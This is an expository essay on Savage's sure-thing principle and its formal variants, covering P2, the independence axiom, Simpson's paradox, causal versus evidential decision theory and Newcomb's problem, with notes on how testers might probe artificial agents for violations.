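# The sure-thing principle: what it says, how people violate it, and how to test artificial agents for it

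## What the sure-thing principle says

The sure-thing principle is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. If a person would choose one option over another after learning that an event had happened, and would make the same choice after learning that it had not, then they should make that choice even when they don't know whether it happened. The American statistician Leonard Savage named the rule and built a theory of rational choice around it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). His theory provided much of the formal basis for Bayesian statistics, which treats every kind of uncertainty as probability. Economists and psychologists still compare people's actual choices with what the theory prescribes.

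The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found choices in which many people seem to break the sure-thing principle, and researchers now give language models the same kinds of choices. Whether a choice breaks the principle can depend on the version used, because several related rules share the name and a chooser can obey one while breaking another.

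### A businessman and an election

Savage introduced the principle with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property. The result of the coming presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. The businessman concludes that he would buy if the Republican won and also if the Democrat won, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage thought that no other principle of decision outside logic won such ready acceptance, except perhaps the assumption that a person can rank the options consistently. He also conceded that decisions this easy are rare.

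In Savage's vocabulary, a state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the choice. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "the Republican wins" contains every state in which the Republican wins. An act is an option, and a consequence is what the person gets from an act in a particular state. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

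The scheme can handle any uncertainty about what an act would bring about by adding states. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet, the two states of the egg become four, one for each combination of the two unknowns. A tester has to keep this in mind, since a subject may be considering states that the question left out.

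Expected utility is the usual way to turn this into a number. Give each consequence x a utility u(x), which measures how much the person values it, and give each state s a probability p(s). The expected utility of an act f is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s

Suppose that buying is worth 10 to the businessman under a Republican president and 4 under a Democrat, and that not buying is worth 0 either way. If p is the chance of a Republican victory, the expected utility of buying is 10p + 4(1 − p), which is above 0 whatever p is. He needs no opinion about the election at all. (He does need the purchase to have no influence on who wins.)

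Savage started from preferences between acts, not from probabilities and utilities. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet seven postulates chooses as if by computing expected utility with some p and some u. The first postulate, P1, is that the person can compare any two acts and that the comparisons are transitive, meaning that a person who ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, ranks f at least as high as h. Savage did not adopt the sure-thing principle as his second postulate, although it might look like the natural choice.

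### From knowledge to P2

Savage stated the principle fairly formally for two acts, f and g, and an event E. If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that E holds, and would not prefer f to g knowing that E fails, then the person does not prefer f to g. He added that if the person would definitely prefer g to f knowing that E holds, and would not prefer f to g knowing that E fails, then the person definitely prefers g to f, provided that the person does not consider E virtually impossible.

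Savage did not make the principle a formal postulate because it uses the word "knowing". His theory is built only on preferences between acts, and the principle would have added what he called "new undefined technical terms referring to knowledge and possibility". Those terms would have been mathematically useless without still more postulates to govern them. He therefore kept the principle as a loose idea to guide his search for formal postulates.

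His way of getting rid of "knowing" is ingenious. If a person knows that E holds, then whatever f and g would have yielded outside E should not matter. So nothing is lost by altering both acts until they yield the same thing outside E, and then finding out which of the altered acts the person prefers, with no knowledge about E at all. The person prefers f to g "given E" if the altered f beats the altered g. But this works only if it makes no difference which shared consequence fills the space outside E. Savage's second postulate, P2, is the assumption that it makes none:

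P2 (separability). Let f and g agree with each other outside E, and let f′ and g′ also agree with each other outside E. Inside E, let f′ agree with f, and g′ with g. Then the person ranks f at least as high as g if and only if the person ranks f′ at least as high as g′.

A horse race example from *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) helps explain the principle. Three horses are running, and E is the event that horse A or horse B wins.

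| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The upper and lower pairs of bets differ only in the last column, where the two bets within each pair share the same entry, called the common consequence. Someone who prefers f to g presumably thinks A is more likely to win than B, and the prize for C should not change that. By P2, the same person must prefer f′ to g′.

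Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies P2, and the proof takes two lines:

EU(f) − EU(g) = Σ p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))], summed over the states in E only, because the acts cancel outside E.

EU(f′) − EU(g′) is the same sum, because f′ matches f and g′ matches g inside E.

The two differences are equal, so they have the same sign. In the horse race, both equal [p(A) − p(B)] × [u($100) − u($0)], which does not depend on the common consequence.

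Pawitan and Lee point out that P2 relates four acts, while the businessman considers only two, buying and not buying. They think his story better illustrates dominance, the rule that an act is better if it does better in every case. The story and the postulate do look different as written, but it took others some time to settle how much they really differ.

Savage treated a person's choice after learning that E holds as part of a plan, in answer to the doubt that this choice has much to do with "better given E" in the constructed sense. Before any news arrives, the person can adopt one of four plans: f whatever happens, g whatever happens, f if E holds and g if it fails, or the reverse. Savage showed that a best plan can have the person choose g under E exactly when they do not prefer f to g given E. The construction therefore describes someone who plans for the news and then carries out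 the plan.

### When the probabilities are known

In a horse race nobody hands the bettor the probabilities. In a casino somebody more or less does, and there the theory can work with lotteries, which are lists of consequences with stated probabilities. The counterpart of P2 for lotteries is the independence axiom. Take lotteries L, M and N, and a probability α greater than 0 and at most 1. Then:

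A person prefers L to M if and only if the person prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N.

The mixture αL + (1 − α)N means flipping a coin that lands heads with probability α, then playing L on heads and N on tails. The mixture αM + (1 − α)N replaces L with M. Both give N on tails, so the choice between them should depend only on whether the person prefers L or M.

Pawitan and Lee call this the fourth axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) says it first appeared in print in 1950, in work by Jacob Marschak and by John Nash.

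The independence axiom directly implies P2 for events with known probabilities. Changing the common consequence means replacing N with another lottery, and under the axiom the preference between the mixtures always matches the preference between L and M, whatever N is. Deriving the axiom from P2 takes more steps, because P2 allows a tester to change the common part of two mixtures but not to remove it, whereas the axiom also covers the comparison of L with M on their own. Fishburn and Wakker therefore describe the two conditions as equivalent under known probabilities, but in a less elementary way than people have sometimes thought.

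A fair coin illustrates the argument. Suppose that someone ranks L at least as high as M but prefers ½M + ½N to ½L + ½N. By P2, the preference stays the same if we replace N with L in both options, so the person prefers ½M + ½L to ½L + ½L, which is just L. If we replace N with M instead, the person prefers M to ½L + ½M. Together, these preferences imply that the person prefers M to L, which contradicts the original ranking. The proof assumes that the person cares only about probabilities, not about which side of the coin carries which prize. Repeating the argument covers every fractional weight, and an assumption of continuity covers the rest.

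### Reasoning case by case

Most decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" as another name for P2. Savage only partly answered whether P2 merely formalizes the businessman's reasoning or goes beyond it, and this usage obscures the question.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, showed that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to a case-by-case dominance condition. The condition applies when the states are divided into non-overlapping events E₁ to Eₙ that together cover every possibility. For each event, it compares "f there and h elsewhere" with "g there and h elsewhere", where h is some third act. If the version with f is at least as good in every comparison, then f is at least as good as g. If it is also strictly better in at least one, then f is strictly better than g. Savage had already proved that P2 implies this condition. The converse circulated as a folk theorem,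 but Baccelli and Hartmann could not find an existing elementary proof.

We can prove that P2 implies dominance by changing a plan one case at a time. We start with "buy whatever happens" and replace buying with not buying in the Republican case only. The two plans differ only if the Republican wins, and buying is better in that case, so by P2 the change makes the plan worse, whatever the plan specifies for the Democratic case. We then replace buying with not buying in the Democratic case too, which again makes the plan worse. The plan is now "never buy", and by transitivity it ranks below "buy whatever happens".

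For the converse, take two acts that differ inside E and agree outside it. Suppose one is preferred inside E for some particular common consequence outside it. Since the acts agree outside E, neither is worse there. By dominance, the act preferred inside E is then preferred overall whatever the common consequence is, which is P2.

Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, concluded that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle. This is compatible with Baccelli and Hartmann's conclusion because the two papers define "better given E" differently. Liu counted f as better only if it is preferred with every possible filler, while Baccelli and Hartmann needed a single one. Liu's counterexample is abstract, but a traveller's preferences can illustrate it. Her holiday, at the sea or in the mountains, may depend on a coin toss. She likes the two equally but hates not knowing what to pack,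 so she prefers either destination for certain to any arrangement that depends on the toss. If tails means the sea, she wants the sea on heads, and if tails means the mountains, she wants the mountains on heads. Changing only the common consequence, where she goes on tails, reverses her preference, so she violates P2. But neither destination is better given heads with every filler, so on Liu's reading the sure-thing principle never applies to her and she cannot violate it.

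Savage also drew another postulate, P3, from the principle. It concerns consequences rather than acts. Under P3, a person ranks consequence x at least as high as consequence y if and only if they rank getting x on an event E at least as high as getting y on E, with everything else equal. Savage exempted null events, those on which no difference between acts ever matters to the person. P3 allows knowledge of an event to change which act looks best, but not which consequence is better.

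Savage himself gives an apparent counterexample to P3. Someone going to a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but switches to the racket on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense. The relevant consequences are experiences such as a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else is in the water, and the person's ranking of these does not change. This defence makes P3 partly a rule about how to describe consequences. A tester who offers an umbrella as the prize and uses rain as the event will find violations of P3 that are not evidence of irrationality.

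P2 and P3 are logically independent. A person whose prizes are worth more in some states than in others can satisfy P2 and break P3. A person who assigns a probability to every event but does not rank lotteries by expected utility can satisfy P3 and break P2. Baccelli and Hartmann found that P3 has its own dominance form, in which f yields one known consequence in each case and g yields another. The cases in P2's form can leave the consequences uncertain, since a Republican president might still raise or lower property taxes. Baccelli and Hartmann then combined the two forms into one condition, which they proposed as a formal statement of everything Savage had meant by the sure-thing principle. This condition allows arguments that mix the two kinds of case. Suppose a third, independent candidate is in the race, and the businessman prefers buying whoever wins. He might know exactly what a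 Republican victory would do to the property but have only an overall preference for buying if either rival won. He can still conclude that he should buy.

### Why the cases must not overlap

Every formal version above divides the states into events that do not overlap. That condition is easy to drop by accident, because "better if this, better if that, and one of the two must be true" sounds convincing whether or not the events overlap.

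In an example with three equally likely states, f gives 2 units less utility than g in states 1 and 3, and 3 units more in state 2.

| What the chooser takes as given | Average advantage of f over g |
|---|---|
| State 1 or state 2 | (−2 + 3) / 2 = +½ |
| State 2 or state 3 | (3 − 2) / 2 = +½ |
| Nothing | (−2 + 3 − 2) / 3 = −⅓ |

Given that state 1 or 2 holds, f is better, and the same is true given that state 2 or 3 holds. At least one of these must be the case, yet f is worse overall. The argument from cases counts state 2 twice, and state 2 is the only one in which f does well. An overall average is a weighted average of the averages in separate cases only if each state belongs to exactly one case. With the cases "1 or 2" and "3", the overall average is ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × (−2) = −⅓.

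Aumann, Hart and Perry (2005), in *Conditioning and the Sure-Thing Principle*, resolved a conceptual puzzle about the principle by closely examining conditional probability, and the same approach helps here. Suppose an informant promises to rule out either state 1 or state 3. In state 1 the informant always rules out state 3. In state 2 the informant could truthfully rule out either one, and chooses between them by, say, tossing a fair coin. So when the chooser hears "not state 3", state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, and the average advantage of f is (2 × (−2) + 3) / 3 = −⅓. The other message gives the same figure. Unlike the two events, the two messages never occur together, so the principle applies to them, and the chooser prefers g after either message and also beforehand, as the principle requires.

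### Knowledge after all

Stating the principle in terms of messages brings back the word "knowledge", which Savage had worked to avoid. In 1954 he had no formal model of knowledge to draw on. Jaakko Hintikka published one in 1962, and Robert Aumann published one for several people in 1976. In *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, Samet (2022) used Aumann's model to state the principle in two ways, both in the terms of the businessman's story.

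Samet called one of them "follow the knowledgeable". If a person knows today what she will decide tomorrow, when she will know more, then she should decide the same today. The other is "independence of irrelevant knowledge". Tomorrow the businessman will know either "Republican" or "Democrat". If he would decide the same way in both cases, then only what the two cases have in common can be relevant to the decision. That is "one or the other", which he already knows. Samet proved the two formulations equivalent.

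The sure-thing principle can also be stated with two people instead of one person who learns more. Samet's version has two agents, Adam and Eve, who might be doctors who want what is best for the same patient. If Adam knows what Eve has decided, and knows that she knows everything he does, he should make the same decision. This version shows two assumptions that are easy to miss in the businessman's case. The two agents must want the same thing, so the argument would fail if the businessman's tastes changed overnight. The one who knows less must also be aware that the other knows at least as much.

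Bringing in a second person, or a second day, helps because in the standard model a person at any given moment either has learned the election result or has not. The model therefore can't describe what someone who has learned it would do if she knew less. *Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) responds to this difficulty by reading the principle as counterfactual. On this reading, if someone takes the same action in every case where she is better informed, she would also take it if she were more ignorant, even if she is never actually ignorant. The paper adds counterfactual states to the model to represent what she would do if she knew less.

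### Three things to test

A tester can turn these ideas into questions in three ways.

| Version | What the tester asks | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing principle | f or g, knowing that E holds; knowing that E fails; not knowing | f in both known cases, g in the unknown one |
| P2 | f or g with one common consequence; f′ or g′ with another | f in one choice, g′ in the other |
| Independence axiom | L or M alone; then each mixed with the same N | L alone, but the mixture with M |

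The known-against-unknown version is closest to the businessman example. It requires either real news about the event or a contingent question, which asks what someone would choose if the event happened. Tversky and Shafir used this version in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They suggested that people may have one reason to accept an offer if the event occurs and a different reason if it does not, but no clear reason while they wait to find out.

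P2 can be tested with two ordinary choices and no reference to knowledge. The two options in each choice share a consequence, which changes from one choice to the other. Baccelli and Hartmann consider this the easiest format to test, though they find the dominance format more attractive as a standard of rationality. Allais's gambles follow this pattern, with stated probabilities. The mixture version also needs stated probabilities, and the subject must understand a lottery whose prize is another lottery.

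All three versions share a weakness, because a choice does not always reveal a preference. Someone who finds f and g equally good may pick f in one question and g′ in the next without violating the principle. Savage thought it important to establish preferences through choices rather than introspection, so he looked for a way to detect indifference through choices too. He suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the acts in every state. If the person is indifferent, they should choose whichever act carries the bonus. He admitted that this begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what the person would consider a small bonus.

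## Check that the choice does not influence the event

Savage's businessman can ignore the presidential election because his purchase will not change who wins. Savage did not include this assumption in the sure-thing principle, and without it the principle can lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed this by changing the story in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982). In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, adds that the businessman believes the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, whether or not he buys.

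### An election the buyer can swing

Suppose that buying raises the Democrat's chance from 0.3 to 0.7, with these payoffs in units of utility:

| | Democrat wins | Republican wins | Chance of a Democratic win | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −90 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 20 = −57 |
| Do not buy | −100 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23 |

Whoever wins, the businessman is 10 better off if he has bought, so he should buy once the election is over. He should not buy before it, because buying early also moves 0.4 of probability from the Republican to the Democrat. If he doesn't buy, a Democratic victory leaves him 110 worse off than a Republican one, so the shift lowers his expected payoff by 0.4 × 110 = 44. After adding the 10 he gains from buying, he is still 34 worse off in expectation than if he doesn't buy.

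A much weaker influence would have the same effect. If buying raised the Democrat's chance only from 0.3 to 0.4, the buyer's expected loss from the shift would be 11, more than the 10 he gains. The loss and gain are equal when the chance rises by 10/110, or about 0.09. When an event matters far more to the chooser than the choice does, even a slight influence on the event can determine which option is better.

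A subject who says "buy" to both contingent questions and "don't buy" when the result is unknown has calculated correctly here, so a tester would be wrong to score those answers as a violation.

P2 survives the example. Savage's theory uses one set of probabilities over the states for every act, so "the Democrat wins" can't be an event in his sense if its probability depends on the act. But the businessman can describe the states more finely, by what would happen under each choice. If his purchase never costs the Democrat the election, there are three of them:

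| | Democrat wins either way (0.3) | Democrat wins only if he buys (0.4) | Republican wins either way (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −90 | −90 | 20 |
| Do not buy | −100 | 10 | 10 |

The expected utilities are again −57 and −23, but buying is no longer better in every column. It is worse by 100 in the middle column, so the argument from cases does not apply.

It is easy to make the same mistake in everyday life. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have more fun if she doesn't study. She concludes that she need not study. The argument would work only if studying had no effect on her chance of passing.

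### Doing and observing

To state the missing condition exactly, Pearl had to distinguish performing an act from observing that it occurs. The ordinary conditional probability P(B | f) is the probability of an event B given the observation that f occurs. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl writes P(B | do(f)) for the probability of B if someone deliberately brings f about.

The two can differ even when f has no effect on B. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. The businessman buys with probability 0.8 when it is strong and 0.2 when it is weak. The Democrat wins with probability 0.7 in a strong economy and 0.3 in a weak one, and the purchase does not affect the vote. A neighbour who sees the businessman buy can infer that the economy is probably strong, and should put the Democrat's chance at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the neighbour sees him hold back,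 the figure is 0.38. But if the neighbour knew that a coin flip had decided whether he bought, the purchase would be no evidence about the economy, and the Democrat's chance would stay at 0.5.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general formula. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes:

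P(economy, purchase, winner) = P(economy) × P(purchase | economy) × P(winner | economy)

To calculate with do(buy), we delete the factor for the purchase, because the economy no longer determines it, and keep the others:

P(economy, winner | do(buy)) = P(economy) × P(winner | economy)

Summing over the two kinds of economy gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. In Jeffrey's election, an arrow runs from the purchase to the winner, so the factor P(winner | purchase) remains, and the Democrat's chance is 0.7 under do(buy) and 0.3 under do(not buy).

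With this notation Pearl could state what he called the causal sure-thing principle. Let f and g be two acts, and let B be an event that is equally probable under both:

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

If a person prefers f to g when they know that B holds, and also when they know that B does not hold, then they should prefer f to g when they don't know whether B holds.

To prove this, we write each act's expected utility as a weighted average over the two cases. Let p be the probability of B under do(f) and q its probability under do(g). Then:

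EU(f) = p × EU(f given B) + (1 − p) × EU(f given not-B)

EU(g) = q × EU(g given B) + (1 − q) × EU(g given not-B)

If p = q, we can subtract term by term:

EU(f) − EU(g) = p × [EU(f given B) − EU(g given B)] + (1 − p) × [EU(f given not-B) − EU(g given not-B)]

Both brackets are positive, so the whole expression is positive. If p and q differ, the terms can't be paired this way, and g can have the higher expected value if it puts more weight on the case in which both acts do well.

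Equal weights are enough for the conclusion but not always necessary. If the worst consequence of f is better than the best consequence of g, then f is better than g with any weights. Dmitri Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls this uniform dominance. Buying doesn't uniformly dominate not buying in the businessman's case, since the worst result of buying is −90 and the best result of not buying is 10.

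### Betting on other people's recoveries

Jeffrey's was not the earliest counterexample. The statistician Colin Blyth, in *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* (1972), had already devised a guessing game that seems to refute the principle, and there the player has no power over anything except which bet to make. The game can use any data with a certain statistical quirk. Take a file of 200 patient records, showing how many patients recovered:

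| | Mild illness | Severe illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Did not take it | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The patients who took the drug did ten percentage points worse in each severity column but 26 points better in the file as a whole. Statisticians call this Simpson's reversal, or Simpson's paradox. It arises here because most of those who took the drug were only mildly ill to begin with.

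The player can choose option f, which is to draw records at random until one turns up for a patient who took the drug, and bet a dollar that this patient recovered. Option g is the same bet on a patient who did not take the drug. Let B be the event that the chosen patient was mildly ill. A player who knows that B is true should choose g, which wins 90% of the time, against 80% for f. A player who knows that B is false should also choose g, which wins 30% of the time, against 20% for f. But a player who doesn't know whether B is true should choose f, which wins 68% of the time, against 42% for g.

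Pearl's condition fails in this game because choosing f gives an 80% chance that the record belongs to a mildly ill patient, while choosing g gives a 20% chance. The overall figures are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for f and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for g. If the chance of a mildly ill patient were the same under both choices, g would be ahead by exactly 0.10, whatever that chance was.

The same file can support a different decision in which the principle holds. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give the drug to a new patient and can't tell how severe the illness is. The drug can't change how ill the patient already is. If half of such patients are mildly ill, as in the file, and severity is the only thing that affected both who took the drug and who recovered, the chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 without it. The doctor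 should withhold the drug, even though a gambler should bet on the people who took it.

Pearl (2012), in *Judea Pearl on correlation, causation and the psychology of Simpson's paradox*, discusses a real case with the same structure. One kidney stone treatment had the better record for both small and large stones, but the worse record when researchers pooled the patients. It would be absurd to prefer the other treatment just because nobody had measured the stone. Pearl warns against trusting every division of the data, since someone could split patients by eye colour, or by how much pain they felt after treatment, and get different advice each time. His rule is to divide patients by a factor that blocks every path in the causal graph connecting treatment to recovery through an arrow pointing into the treatment. Severity does this in the drug example. Pain after treatment is a bad candidate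 because the treatment may change how many patients fall into each group.

People have disagreed about whether Blyth's game is a counterexample to the sure-thing principle. Blyth concluded that the principle does not apply to options that involve sequential operations, such as repeated drawing. He told Pearl in 2015 that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl insisted that it is one. Gary Malinas, in *Simpson's Paradox*, called the alleged counterexamples spurious.

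Much of the disagreement arises because they had different versions of the principle in mind. Pearl is right that Savage's informal wording does not exclude the game, but Savage's formal theory does. In that theory, a state of this game would have to specify the order in which the records come up. "The patient I bet on was mildly ill" then refers to one of two events, depending on the act: that the first drug-taker in the order was mildly ill, or that the first non-taker was. If we use only the first event, the argument from cases fails. When the first drug-taker was mildly ill, f wins 80% of the time and g wins 42%, so the player should choose f. Sequential drawing matters only because it lets the act select the patient, and a game with a single draw from either of two boxes would raise the same problem.

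### Groups that change size

An act can also make two groups look better without helping anyone. According to a joke often attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, the Okies raised the average intelligence of both states when they moved from Oklahoma to California. This is possible if the migrants were below the Oklahoma average and above the Californian one.

A version of this, called stage migration, occurs when doctors get better at detecting disease. Suppose five people will live for another 2, 4, 12, 20 and 25 years. An old scanner identifies only the first two as ill, and a new one also identifies the third.

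| | Average for people classed as ill | Average for people classed as healthy | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 3 years | 19 years | 12.6 years |
| New scanner | 6 years | 22.5 years | 12.6 years |

Nobody lives longer with the new scanner, but someone who compared the scanners group by group would prefer it in both groups. The new scanner raises the share of people classed as ill from two fifths to three fifths, so the groups have different weights under the two scanners.

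Pearl pointed out that his condition concerns these shares, not the individuals. An act may move people between the groups as long as the groups keep their relative sizes. If it moves as many people one way as the other, the weights don't change, so if it also raises the average in each group, it must raise the overall average.

### Two ways to qualify the principle

Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases in which the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. For an event B and acts f and g, this requires P(B | f) = P(B | g). Pearl instead requires P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)).

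Both remedies rule out the principle in the mayoral election, because the purchase changes the Democrat's chance of winning and is statistically dependent on the result. They differ about the businessman who tends to buy when the economy is strong. The Democrat's chance is 0.62 given that he buys and 0.38 given that he doesn't, so the principle doesn't apply under Jeffrey's restriction. It does apply under Pearl's condition, because the chance is 0.5 whether the businessman is made to buy or made not to. Pearl considered Jeffrey's remedy "obviously an overkill". In medical data, for instance, people of one sex or with more education are often more likely to seek treatment, so treatment is statistically dependent on sex or education even though it changes neither.

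Pearl credited the distinction to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), they argued that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives the resulting formula, which weights the value of each state by the probability that the state would hold if the person did the act. The finer description of the mayoral election works the same way. In two of its three columns, which have a total probability of 0.7, the Democrat would win if the businessman bought.

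The two remedies belong to two theories of rational choice, which differ in the probabilities that they use to compute expected utility:

Evidential decision theory: EU(f) = Σ P(s | f) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s

Causal decision theory: EU(f) = Σ P(s | do(f)) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s

An evidential decision theorist judges f by how good it would be to learn that they had done it, while a causal decision theorist judges f by how much good doing it would bring about.

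### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case in which the two theories give different advice. A person faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a closed blue box, and may take only the blue box or both. The night before, a very reliable predictor scanned the person's brain. The predictor put £1,000,000 in the blue box if the scan indicated that the person would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty.

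| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays £1,000 more in each column. The choice can't alter what the predictor did the night before, so Pearl's condition holds, and a causal decision theorist takes both.

Suppose, as Schwarz does, that the person is 95% confident in the prediction and values money in proportion to its amount. The chance that the blue box is full is 0.95 given that the person takes it alone, and 0.05 given that the person takes both. The evidential expected utilities are 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 for the blue box and 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the blue box and sees no conflict with the sure-thing principle, because on Jeffrey's reading the principle doesn't apply here.

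An argument for taking both boxes closely resembles Samet's version of the principle, in which Adam follows the better-informed Eve. In the argument, a friend has seen inside the blue box and will signal which choice would earn the person more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The person therefore knows the advice in advance, and should apparently take both boxes even without such a friend.

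The evidential decision theorist replies that people who take only the blue box nearly always leave with £1 million, while people who take both usually leave with £1,000, so anyone whose only aim is to get rich should want to be in the first group. On this view, the person's own choice is strong evidence about the contents, which the friend's signal leaves out and reasoning case by case ignores. Causal decision theorists answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. They think the predictor gave the two groups different opportunities, and that everyone who took only the blue box gave up £1,000 for nothing.

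Strangely, an evidential decision theorist will sometimes pay to avoid learning a fact that would help them choose between the boxes. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the blue box unless the person pays £100,000. Once the contents are known, even an evidential decision theorist will take both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw this has probably left the blue box empty. If the prediction is still 95% reliable, looking is worth about £51,000, while paying not to look and then taking only the blue box is worth about £850,000, so the evidential decision theorist pays.

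In less exotic cases, evidential decision theorists can often reach the same answer as causal decision theorists. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The chance of cancer is 0.8 given that a person smokes and 0.2 given that the person doesn't. The evidential expected utilities are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, although smoking is better by 1 with or without cancer. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that the desire is already evidence of the gene. Once a person knows they have the desire, smoking gives no further evidence about the gene, so the two chances of cancer become equal and the evidential theorist smokes too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it assumes that the gene produces some noticeable feeling. It applies equally well to a businessman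 who knows that a strong economy makes him want to buy.

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. Causal decision theory also faces a difficulty that Gallow connects to the sure-thing principle. In one example, a time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, and she can stop only one of them. She knows from the history books that the library burns. If she leans towards stopping the left general, she must infer that the right one has the orders, so causal decision theory recommends stopping the right one. If she then leans towards stopping the right one, it recommends stopping the left. Gallow calls a theory stable if its advice does not change with the chooser's opinion about what she will do. He proved that, given modest assumptions about what makes such a theory plausible, no stable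 theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, even when the principle requires the event to be causally independent of the choice. Evidential decision theory and several newer causal theories are stable.

A tester who uses Newcomb's problem, or any other event correlated with the choice, will detect differences in decision theory as well as mistakes. An evidential decision theorist takes both boxes on learning that the blue box is full, and also on learning that it is empty, but takes only the blue box when its contents are unknown. Testers look for this pattern as a violation of the sure-thing principle, but here it results from applying a theory consistently. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma who expects a similar partner to make the same choice may defect on learning what the partner chose, whichever choice it was, but cooperate when the partner's choice is unknown.

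### Whether the principle needs causal reasoning

Pearl concluded from these cases that no one can derive the principle from logic, the probability calculus, or any other formal system that does not deal explicitly with causation. He argued that Simpson's reversal makes the principle false if we replace "prefers doing f" with "prefers finding that f occurred". In his 2012 essay he also proposed that people reason with something like his own causal calculus. This would explain why almost everyone thinks a drug cannot be bad for men, bad for women and good for people in general, even though the probability calculus alone doesn't rule out such a drug. The explanation is suggestive, but Pearl offered no experiment to support it over others.

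The claim about derivation is too strong. If P(B | f) = P(B | g), the proof by weighted averages works with ordinary conditional probabilities and no mention of causes. Pearl likewise notes that Simpson's reversal can't occur in Blyth's game once the two options give B the same probability. So Jeffrey's restricted principle is a theorem about averages. Causal notions are needed only for the wider principle, which also covers events that are correlated with the act but not affected by it.

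Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, similarly separate causal from non-causal settings. They agree with Pearl that the principle is not a law of logic and can fail. In causal settings they derive it, much as he does, from coherence and a condition of causal independence. In non-causal settings they derive it from temporal coherence, which concerns how a person's present commitments fit with later ones. They found that in these settings it coincides with conglomerability, the condition that a gamble acceptable in every case of a division must be acceptable overall.

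A simple version of the non-causal argument needs only the rules of coherence that Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, describe as standard. One of these rules requires a person who accepts two gambles to accept their sum. Let h be the utility the person gains in each state by holding f instead of g. To prefer f given B is to accept a gamble that pays h if B holds and is called off otherwise. To prefer f given not-B is to accept one that pays h if B fails and is called off otherwise. The sum of the two gambles pays h in every state, so the person must prefer f to g. Miranda and Zaffalon replace the rule about sums with a more general one to accommodate people who do not value money linearly, and under some versions of their rule, accepting the two gambles no longer requires accepting their sum.

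The argument mentions no causes, but it subtracts g from f state by state, which makes sense only if the same state would hold whichever option the person took. Whether that is true of a particular purchase or bet is a causal question, and statistics alone may not answer it. If records show that Democrats win more often in cities where developers have bought land, the purchases may help the Democrats, or developers may buy where they expect Democrats to win. The same figures fit both explanations. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, makes this point with a graph of three variables. Reversing all its arrows leaves every probabilistic independence among the variables unchanged but changes what an intervention would do. Pearl is therefore right about the tester's part of the work, because a tester has to judge whether a question meets the condition before scoring the answers.

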